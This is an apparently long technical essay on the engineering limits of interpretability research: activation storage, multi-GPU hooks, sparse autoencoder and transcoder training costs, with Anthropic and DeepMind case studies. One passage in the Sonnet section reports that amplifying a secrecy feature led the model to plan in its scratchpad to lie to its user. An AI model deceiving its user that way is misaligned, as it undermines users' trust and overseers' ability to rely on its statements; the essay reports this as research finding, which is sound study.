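# Engineering infrastructure as a limit on interpretability research at frontier scale

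## What interpretability research needs from a running model

Interpretability is the study of what AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data, but its internal computations are produced by training, and nobody writes them down. Anyone can test a model from outside by giving it prompts and checking the answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, and that they may miss an intention that does not show in the output.

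Interpretability researchers look at activations. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A machine produces activations when it runs the model on some text, so a downloaded model file doesn't contain any. In ordinary use, the machine overwrites them moments later. Collecting them requires a running model, software that copies the numbers in time, and storage for the copies. For a small model, a single graphics processor (GPU) can handle all of this. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, run on many linked GPUs, and most belong to companies that show outsiders only the input and output text. It is an open question how far this engineering, rather than a lack of good methods or good researchers, determines which interpretability work gets done.

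### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one receives the words "From the river she walked up to the bank". It first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The length of this list is the model's width. At this stage "bank" has the same list it would have in a sentence about loans. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so "river" can change the list for "bank". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

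Neither part of a layer replaces the list. Each adds its result to what is already there, so for layer *l*:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. One reading captures their combined output, which helps explain why so many methods start there. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so there is more to read inside a layer.

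### Hooks, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a point in a model. PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers run open models, calls the hook each time that part of the model has computed its output. According to PyTorch's reference page for *register_module_forward_hook*, the hook receives the input and the output and may return a value that replaces the output. Copying and replacing values is enough for a large share of interpretability research, and hooks do both reliably when a model runs in plain PyTorch. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which run large models fast for many requests at once, gain some of their speed by compiling and merging steps, and a hook on a merged step may never run.

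The simplest use of a copied activation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from it. For example, a researcher can collect activations from statements labeled true or false, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, gives the probability that the statement with activation *h* is true. If each activation has 768 numbers, the probe has 769 parameters. It takes little compute to train, but on its own it shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

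Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a vector along that direction and α sets the strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to obtain *v*, by subtracting the activation on negative text from the activation on positive text. If adding this vector makes the model's answers more positive, the direction has a causal influence on the output.

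Both techniques usually start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents many more concepts than its stream has numbers, as overlapping directions, so that any single number responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small network with an encoder, which turns the activation *h* into a much longer list *z* with few active entries, and a decoder *D*, which rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

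loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises active entries, and λ sets how heavily. Training could lower this penalty without switching any entries off, by shrinking every entry of *z* and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Researchers typically prevent this by holding each direction at length one. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries. Each direction in the trained decoder is a feature. Many features match a concept that people can recognise, but a person or another model still has to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

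Compute requirements begin to grow with SAEs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method trains a new network for every layer under study, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes SAEs with 24,576 features trained on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test subject. The encoder and decoder of one such SAE have about 38 million parameters, against roughly 7 million in one layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE took 20 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and used a billion tokens of text. Training 36 of them took 720 GPU-hours, and the team also trained a further set for the MLPs.

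More spending does not guarantee a faithful result, either. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What each method demands

For planning an experiment, what a method claims to explain matters less than what it asks of the running model.

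| Demand | Typical methods | What the running model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Read one layer | Probes; applying a finished SAE | One hook and a copy of one list per token |
| Read all layers | Cross-layer transcoders | Hooks throughout, with copies that grow with depth |
| Change activations mid-run | Steering; activation patching | Write access at a chosen layer and token |
| Take gradients | Tracing an output back to inputs or features | A backward pass through the model |
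| Train a second model on activations | SAEs; models that put activations into words | Millions or billions of activations, plus GPUs for the second model |

Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, reconstruct each MLP's output from its input so that researchers can follow features from layer to layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training them, reports a run on Llama-3.2-1B, a small, open 16-layer model from Meta. The run used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Saving the activations for such work typically takes several terabytes.

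Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt, replaces the matching activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer changes. Results can vary a good deal with the choice of prompts and the measure of success, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). Patching every layer at every position of a 20-token prompt takes 240 runs on GPT-2 small and 1,920 on a model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3.

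Gradients provide a faster way to estimate these patching effects. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each internal number changed slightly, so one backward pass from output to input can estimate all the effects together. But the backward pass requires keeping each layer's activations from the forward pass in memory, and an ordinary inference server discards them. A researcher who wants gradients will often have to load the model in training software instead of using the faster inference server.

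Methods that put activations into words make the heaviest demands. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) distinguishes natural language autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing activations, from activation oracles, which learn from question-answer pairs about what the model under study was processing. Barez and colleagues observe that the model producing the explanations usually starts as a copy of the one under study, because this tends to work better than starting from a different model. Explaining a frontier model this way would mean running one frontier model and training another.

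### How much space activations take

The space that a set of saved activations needs follows from one multiplication:

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, according to Hugging Face. At two bytes per number, one reading of the residual stream at each layer takes 12 × 768 × 2 = 18,432 bytes per token, or about 18 kB. The readings for a billion tokens, the amount in the 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, therefore fill about 18 TB, while the text itself takes 2 GB at two bytes per token. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, notes that SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, stores four bytes per number by default, which would double the 18 TB to about 37 TB.

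Larger models are wider as well as deeper, so they produce more activation data per token. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports that storing the activations from one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, takes 8 KiB per token, or 9.54 TiB for 1.28 billion tokens. All 32 layers would take about 305 TiB. Disks must also deliver the data quickly, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that processes each batch in very little time. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that training one SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk.

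Researchers can avoid saving activations to disk by generating them as the SAE trains. In *Llama Scope* (2024), the language model filled a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever half of them had been used. This needs hardly any disk space, but it takes more compute because the language model has to run again for each new round of SAE training.

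Koriagin and colleagues found a compromise that needs less storage. They fixed the total amount of SAE training and varied the number of distinct activations, replaying the smaller sets many times. Quality rose steeply with the size of the set and then levelled off. For an SAE with 16,000 features, 20 million activations (about 153 GiB) did nearly as well as 1.28 billion, which is 64 times as many. The required set grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, however, so at 128,000 features the reduction was only eightfold. If the same proportion held up to the 16 million features of the GPT-4 experiment, the set would need some 20 billion activations. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 128,000 features and models of eight billion parameters, but it suggests that replaying activations helps least when storage needs are greatest.

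Compression also helps if done carefully. Yeung trained SAEs on compressed activations from GPT-2 small and counted how many of the original SAE's features reappeared. For comparison, retraining on unchanged data with a different random seed recovered only 23.0% of them. Crudely rounding each number to four bits recovered 15.6%, but putting every position in the activation vector on a common scale before rounding raised this to 38.0% with files of the same size. Storing each number in two bytes recovered 60.6%. Changing a millionth of the numbers by the smallest possible step was enough to cut recovery to 70.5%, so much of the apparent damage comes from the instability of SAE training itself. The results cover two small models and fairly short training runs, so four-bit storage is a reasonable but unproven choice for a frontier model.

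### Models spread over many GPUs

At one byte per parameter, a model needs about a gigabyte of GPU memory for every billion parameters. *Model Parallelism*, a chapter by the model-hosting company Baseten, applies this to DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The weights alone are too large for a B200, one of Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs. Four B200s have 720 GB in total, which leaves 49 GB for everything else a running model has to keep in memory, too little for practical use. The model therefore has to be split across several GPUs, and there are several ways to do this.

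In tensor parallelism, the GPUs each hold a slice of every weight matrix, process the same tokens, and combine their results over fast links. In pipeline parallelism, one group of GPUs runs the lower layers and passes its activations to the next group, which runs the layers above. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of a layer's many alternative MLPs, called experts, for each token. Each GPU holds some of the experts. NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM*, part of the manual for its inference software, also lists data parallelism, in which whole copies of the model handle different requests. The usual setup, described in vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling*, is tensor parallelism within a node and pipeline parallelism across nodes. A model on two nodes of eight GPUs would have half its layers on each node, with every layer split into eight slices.

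Each way of splitting a model across GPUs scatters the activations differently. Under pipeline parallelism, early and late layers sit on different machines, so a method that reads every layer has to gather data across machines. Under tensor parallelism, a hook inside an MLP gets only one slice of the neurons. The residual stream, however, is normally complete on every GPU once they have combined their results, so careless code running on eight GPUs saves it eight times. Under expert parallelism, a hook on an expert receives only the tokens that the router sent there. Putting the pieces back together in the right order is conceptually simple, but someone has to write the code, and a mistake may produce plausible numbers instead of an error message.

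When a hook acts matters as well as where it acts. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes the two phases in which a server answers a request. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt in parallel, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by memory, because each step rereads the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens. Activation harvesting, running a model over a large body of text and saving its activations, needs only prefill because the text already exists. Steering an answer or monitoring it as it appears requires a hook that runs during decode, adding any delay again at each new token. Some large services run the two phases on separate machines, so the activations for the prompt and the answer are in different places.

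### Four possible shortages

An experiment on a frontier model can stall for lack of software, storage, compute or access to activations. Researchers who use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, have access to activations from the start. For a closed model, outsiders normally have black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs only, unless the developer grants white-box access to activations, gradients or weights. Software can be an obstacle when no available tool can place hooks in a model on sixteen GPUs and still run it at a usable speed. Researchers also need enough disk space, fast enough reads from it, and enough compute for both the model under study and any SAE or explainer they train on it.

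A team short of disks or GPUs can buy more and, within limits, substitute one for the other. Software takes months of skilled work to write, but once someone publishes it, everyone else can use it. Access to a closed model depends on its owner's consent, whatever the team's budget. A team with all four may still learn little if its method captures too little of what the model computes, which was the problem with the 16 million features in GPT-4.

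## Training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had software for studying models spread across several machines more than two years before it trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a production model. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool and the problem it was meant to solve. Researchers were used to working in notebooks, using PyTorch hooks on a model that fitted on one GPU. They had no obvious way to keep doing this once a model outgrew a single machine.

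### Garcon

A researcher started a Garcon server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model. Garcon detected the model's configuration and the number of GPUs it needed. The researcher then connected from a notebook and attached short functions to named points inside the model. These functions, which Garcon's documentation calls probes, are hooks rather than trained classifiers. Switching off one neuron to see its effect took a few lines of code. Researchers could also run a backward pass to get gradients, or download the model's weights.

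The server ran one process per GPU. One process listened for requests and passed each one to all the others, which carried it out in sync. The first process then gathered and returned the results, so a researcher who wanted layer 40 didn't need to know which machine held it.

Garcon also ran researchers' own code on the server where the activations were. For example, a hook at each layer could find the ten tokens in a million texts that most activate each neuron by keeping a running top ten and discarding everything else. According to Elhage and colleagues, sending all the activations back to the notebook would have made this kind of job orders of magnitude slower.

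Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running large models. The interpretability team soon used it for nearly everything, including models small enough for a notebook, because its server stayed on and they didn't have to wait for a model to load. Other laboratories could copy the design, but they could hardly reuse the code because it depended on Anthropic's own models and cluster. One member of the team left to do independent research, found the open-source tools extremely frustrating, and wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library modelled on Garcon's interface. According to the TransformerLens documentation, plenty of open problems need only a small model and a notebook, so infrastructure does not limit all interpretability research.

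### Three dictionaries for one layer

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used SAEs to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Nobody knew whether SAEs would also work on a production model. The engineering might have been too hard, or large models might have worked differently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) settled much of this by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

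The team trained SAEs only on the residual stream at the middle layer. The stream is narrower than the MLP, so the SAE needs less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They also suspected that models spread some features over several layers. Since the stream is a running sum of layer outputs, an SAE trained on it may capture features that earlier layers computed in parts.

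They trained three SAEs and counted a feature as dead if it never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Features that fired (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a concept that comes up once in 50 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample. Still, 22 million dead features waste a lot of memory and computation, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

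An SAE of this size is itself a large model. Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's width, but if it were 4,096, the same as Llama-3.1 8B's, the encoder and decoder would together have 2 × 33,554,432 × 4,096, or about 275 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 has. At two bytes each, they would take up about 550 GB, before counting the extra values that training keeps for every parameter. According to a discussion among the researchers in *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, the team's earlier SAEs had run on one GPU. For Sonnet, the team also had to write tensor parallelism for the SAE to split it across many GPUs.

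The smallest of the three sizes has since become much easier to train. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single GPU by using lower-precision arithmetic. The tests used one layer from each of two small models, whose narrower residual streams also mean that an SAE has fewer parameters for the same number of features.

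### Dividing a compute budget

A bigger SAE can learn more features, but each training step then costs more, so a fixed budget pays for fewer steps. If *F* is the number of features and *S* the number of steps, the compute is roughly

C = k × F × S

where *k* depends on things the team held constant, such as the width of the stream. The researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of *F* and *S* and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best *F* and the best *S* also followed power laws, and because their product has to match the budget, the two exponents add up to one. The exponent for features came out somewhat higher. With exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, say, ten times the compute should go into 3.5 times as many features and 2.8 times as many steps.

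Templeton and colleagues used the fitted curves to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. They chose learning rates similarly, extrapolating from smaller runs and then trying a narrow range of values. This avoided a compute-intensive search at full size.

The curves can help a team decide how to spend its compute, but they predict training loss, not whether the resulting dictionary explains the model. The loss here was the reconstruction error plus five times the sparsity penalty. Low values tended to go with interpretable features, but the team had little confidence that it was the best measure. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread that other weightings of the two terms gave qualitatively similar results. They added that losses with different weightings can't be compared, so the choice of weighting depends on which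 features prove useful.

### Why the activations need shuffling

An SAE adjusts its weights after each batch of activations. The language model produces activations in the order of the text, so neighbouring activations usually come from the same document. Without shuffling, a batch from a legal contract would push the SAE towards legal features, and the next batch, from a cookery forum, would push it in a different direction. Shuffling makes each batch a random sample of the whole dataset. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which used a related method, later reported significantly worse results without shuffling and suggested that a partial shuffle might work as well as a full one. *Llama Scope* uses a partial shuffle, mixing only the activations in its buffer at the time.

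With a toy model, one machine can load all the activations into memory, shuffle them and write them back. This stops working once the dataset is larger than the machine's memory. Reading activations from disk in random order is too slow, because storage systems handle long continuous reads far faster than billions of small scattered ones.

Anthropic described its solution in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the post, the team had 100 TB of activations to shuffle. At 8 KiB per token, the figure for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, that would be about 12 billion tokens. The first version of the shuffle reread the entire dataset for every chunk of output and became a bottleneck lasting days. If each machine could hold 1 TB, for example, the shuffle would produce 100 chunks and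 read 100 TB for each, or 10,000 TB in total. Doubling the dataset would double both the number of chunks and the length of each read, so the total amount of data read would quadruple.

The team replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. With the same illustrative numbers, two passes are enough:

1. Split the input into 100 parts of 1 TB and give each part to a separate job.
2. Each job sends every activation in its part to one of 100 buckets, chosen at random. It writes 100 files of about 10 GB, one per bucket.
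3. A second set of jobs takes one bucket each. A job collects the 100 files for its bucket, about 1 TB in total, and loads them into memory.
4. It puts them in random order and writes out a finished chunk.

Any activation can end up in any position, yet the jobs read the data only twice, for a total of 200 TB instead of 10,000 TB. The jobs within a pass don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once. For larger datasets, another pass first divides each bucket into smaller ones. If a job can write to 100 buckets, each extra pass multiplies the maximum dataset size by 100.

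Database engineers have long sorted large files in much the same way, but someone on an interpretability team still had to build this and keep it running. In their list of contributions, Templeton and colleagues credit named people with the shuffle, with scaling up the collection of activations, and with fast data loading during training. They also give credit for a system that manages jobs that depend on one another, and for a set of standard runs that the team repeated to catch accidental regressions.

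### Finding examples for millions of features

To name the features, the Sonnet team wanted the texts that activate each one most strongly, as well as random examples from evenly spaced bands between zero and the feature's maximum activation. It wanted the random examples because a feature can seem to represent one concept at its strongest activations but respond to many different things at weaker ones.

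*Enterprise AI Analysis* describes a search over 100 million data points for millions of features. For the largest SAE, this means more than three quadrillion pairs of feature and data point. The activation is zero for nearly all of them, but a program still has to find the nonzero ones. Anthropic divided the work into shards and combined the results in several passes.

The search for each feature's strongest examples can be exact even if no machine processes all the data. Suppose 1,000 jobs each process 100,000 data points and keep the 20 strongest examples they find for each feature. Any example in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 for the job that processed it, so merging the 1,000 lists gives the exact top 20. Garcon's running top ten used the same idea on a smaller scale. The evenly spaced bands take more work because their boundaries depend on each feature's maximum, which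 isn't known until the lists are merged. The researchers also need the feature's strength on every token around each example, which the browser displays as highlighting.

### What the features could and could not do

The pipeline let researchers search a production model for concepts they cared about. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code, sycophantic praise and secrecy. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its usual maximum, Sonnet wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

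Steering vectors, which take less compute to build than an SAE, could sometimes steer the model as well as SAE features. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered the model successfully and built a vector for each from a few positive and negative examples. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features, and the other five failed to steer usefully. The researchers hadn't tuned the vectors systematically, and they acknowledged that with more examples the vectors might equal or beat the features. They saw an SAE's main advantage as finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

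The largest SAE also missed many features. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in that SAE. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They estimated that getting every feature at every layer by the same method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. Better shuffling would not solve that problem, and they called for more efficient algorithms, so at this point the limit was partly the method.

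### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer, but not how the model computes one feature from another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer *l* is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

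ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here *a*₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and *D*₁→ₗ is the decoder matrix that carries them to layer *l*.

Take a model with four layers. Features at layer 1 need four decoders, one for each layer they write to. Features at layer 2 need three, those at layer 3 need two, and those at layer 4 need one, which makes ten. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, every feature writes to its own layer only, and four decoders are enough. For *L* layers the cross-layer total is

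L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

With 1,000 features per layer and a width of 100, each decoder has 100,000 parameters. The four-layer model needs a million decoder parameters. An eight-layer model has 36 decoders and needs 3.6 million parameters for them, nearly four times as many for twice the depth.

| Layers | Decoders, separate transcoders | Decoders, cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
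| 8 | 8 | 36 |
| 17 | 17 | 153 |
| 96 | 96 | 4,656 |

The 17-layer row matches the research model, which has no MLP in its first layer. The growth is quadratic only if the number of features per layer stays the same; if the total is fixed instead, decoder parameters grow in proportion to depth. Encoders add little, since each feature has one encoder vector in either design.

Cross-layer transcoders also increase traffic between GPUs. In Anthropic's setup, each GPU holds some of the features and computes their share of the prediction, and the GPUs then add up their shares. Separate transcoders each predict one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder predicts every layer at once. For the same amount of arithmetic on each GPU, this multiplies the data exchanged by the number of layers in the model. The training data also has to include activations from every layer. A single run of the model produces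 them all, but Anthropic stored activations for training instead of recomputing them, so the network has to carry correspondingly more data to storage.

Ameisen and colleagues judged the extra computation worthwhile. Models often carry the same information through many layers, and a cross-layer feature can represent it once, where separate transcoders would need a copy at each layer. Cross-layer transcoders therefore need fewer features, and with equal training compute they performed better on some measures and about equally on others. The team's code did not skip inactive features. Only around a hundred features are active on a token, so skipping the rest could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

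The result is still an approximation. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in so that the outputs agree exactly, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways.

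In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the assumption behind all of this work, that understanding a network requires training a second one. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters are now understandable as they stand. If he is right, much of the expense was avoidable. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected tracing circuits through raw neurons to yield plenty of insights. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has meanwhile moved its main effort away from fully decomposing models and towards present-day safety work.

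### What Anthropic disclosed about the cost

Anthropic published the number of features in its Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders and the form of the scaling laws. It withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition. The published results show how the optimal number of features grows with compute, but not how much compute any of the three runs used.

*Circuit Tracing* gives more detail. Its largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens, and its largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and trained on about 3 billion tokens. It estimates GPU time only for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features, trained on a billion tokens from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, would take roughly 210 hours on one H100. One with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens from the 9-billion-parameter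 Gemma, would take 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long. The additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model's width and depth account for the rest.

These figures allow a rough guess at the compute used for Haiku. Haiku's largest run had six times the features of the bigger Gemma example and about 5.3 times the tokens. If Haiku had the same width and depth as that Gemma model, the run would have taken around 123,000 H100-hours, or ten days on 512 GPUs. Haiku's real dimensions are not public, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out collecting the activations, failed runs and the engineers' time.

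Outsiders got much of the know-how. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) shared the team's later techniques for training dictionaries. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced a library that produces attribution graphs, the team's maps of how features lead to an output, for popular open-weight models. Repeating the work on Sonnet was harder. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper (2024) praised the experiments but raised concerns about the research. A reader replied that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests themselves, but not the scaling experiment.

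## Gemma Scope and the storage of activations by the petabyte

Anthropic trained its autoencoders on one layer of a model whose weights weren't public. For Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at every layer of two open-weight models. It made them freely available because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set, which they need to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in later ones. To train the SAEs, DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations, or 22.5 petabytes (PB). Its second release, in December 2025, required about five times as much activation data.

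### Covering every layer

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. It also trained SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three of the chat version of the 9B model. According to *Gemma Scope*, the main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. DeepMind published several versions of each SAE, with different numbers of features active at once, for a total of more than 2,000. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an SAE, so different users may want different versions.

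Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens take about 100 TiB for a single location in the 9B model, and about 17 PiB for all locations in the 2B and 9B models. The longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens make up the rest of the 20 PiB.

DeepMind gave the compute for *Gemma Scope* as over 20% of GPT-3's training compute in the paper and about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's in the announcement. The two figures agree. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so 20% of its total is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% of its total is about 6.5 × 10²².

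*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. Each of three places in each layer has four SAEs, covering two sizes and two levels of sparsity. The five models have 188 layers in total, which makes 2,256 SAEs, or 4,512 with the chat versions. These totals exclude transcoders and extra SAEs at selected layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 PB of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, but gives no figure for compute.

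The second release also includes cross-layer transcoders, but only for the two smallest models. McDougall and colleagues adapted code that computes only with active features, so the amount of arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The decoders were still so large that the team had to split them across many chips. To shorten training, the team built each multi-layer model from trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out features that duplicated one from an earlier layer.

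### Reading the activations back

DeepMind's pipeline first runs Gemma over the text, partly shuffles the activations, and writes them to hard drives in files of 10 to 20 GiB. Any number of SAE training runs can then read the same files, so the team could change the sparsity setting and retrain without running Gemma again.

Storing activations saves a lot of compute because an SAE is small next to the model. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so an SAE with 131,072 features has 2 × 3,584 × 131,072, or about 940 million, parameters. Training it takes six operations per parameter, or 5.6 billion per token. Running Gemma takes two operations per parameter, or 18 billion per token. A run that regenerates its own activations therefore does about four times as much arithmetic as one that reads them from disk. For an SAE with 16,384 features, it does 26 times as much.

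Storing activations means the disks must supply them as fast as the chips can process them. In DeepMind's setup, eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, took 45 milliseconds to process one batch for an SAE with 131,072 features. A batch is 4,096 activations, or 59 MB for the 9B model, so the chips get through 1.3 GB per second. Five runs with different sparsity settings would need 6.5 GB per second if each read the data separately. If the disks delivered half of that, the chips would sit idle half the time. Small projects have the same problem. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* reports that with saved activations, reading speed soon becomes the limit instead of compute.

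DeepMind solved this by reading the data once for many runs. Several servers split the data for one place in the model, and each handles one continuous stretch. A server keeps a buffer of batches in memory, sends them to every run that requests them, and replaces the oldest with new ones from disk. Each run tracks which batches it has received, so one that crashes or falls behind can get what it missed when the server goes through the data again. The runs train on somewhat different data in different orders, which the team considered worth the gain in efficiency.

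Long continuous reads also suit hard drives, which are far cheaper than solid-state drives (SSDs). In August 2026, a 30 TB hard drive cost $1,216 and an SSD of the same capacity cost $22,600, according to a storage vendor's index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*.

### When storing is cheaper than recomputing

*Gemma Scope* reports that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Whether this holds for anyone else depends on prices. For a set of *T* tokens:

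cost of one forward pass = T × 2 × N × p

cost of storing = T × L × w × b × s × m

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, which in a mixture-of-experts model leaves out the experts a token doesn't use, and *p* is the price of one operation. *L* is the number of layers saved, *w* the width, *b* the bytes per number, *s* the price of keeping one byte for a month, and *m* the number of months. A team that stores its activations pays for one pass plus the storage. A team that recomputes them pays for a pass in each of its *R* training runs. Storing is cheaper when

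(R − 1) × 2 × N × p > L × w × b × s × m

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. If the GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, 10¹⁸ operations cost $2.72. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* puts standard storage in one region at about $0.02 per GiB per month. The table applies these prices to a billion tokens, with activations from one layer stored for a month at two bytes per number.

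| Model | Active parameters | Width | One forward pass | One month's storage | Runs needed before storing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 2,048 | $16 | $76 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | $44 | $153 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 5,120 | $147 | $191 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | $2,205 | $610 | 2 |

Storing one layer's activations becomes worthwhile sooner for larger dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Their parameter count grows with depth and with the square of the width, while the storage for one layer grows only with the width. Storage becomes worthwhile later for mixture-of-experts models of similar total size, because a pass uses few of their parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more total parameters than Qwen3.5-27B, but a pass takes about a ninth as much compute.

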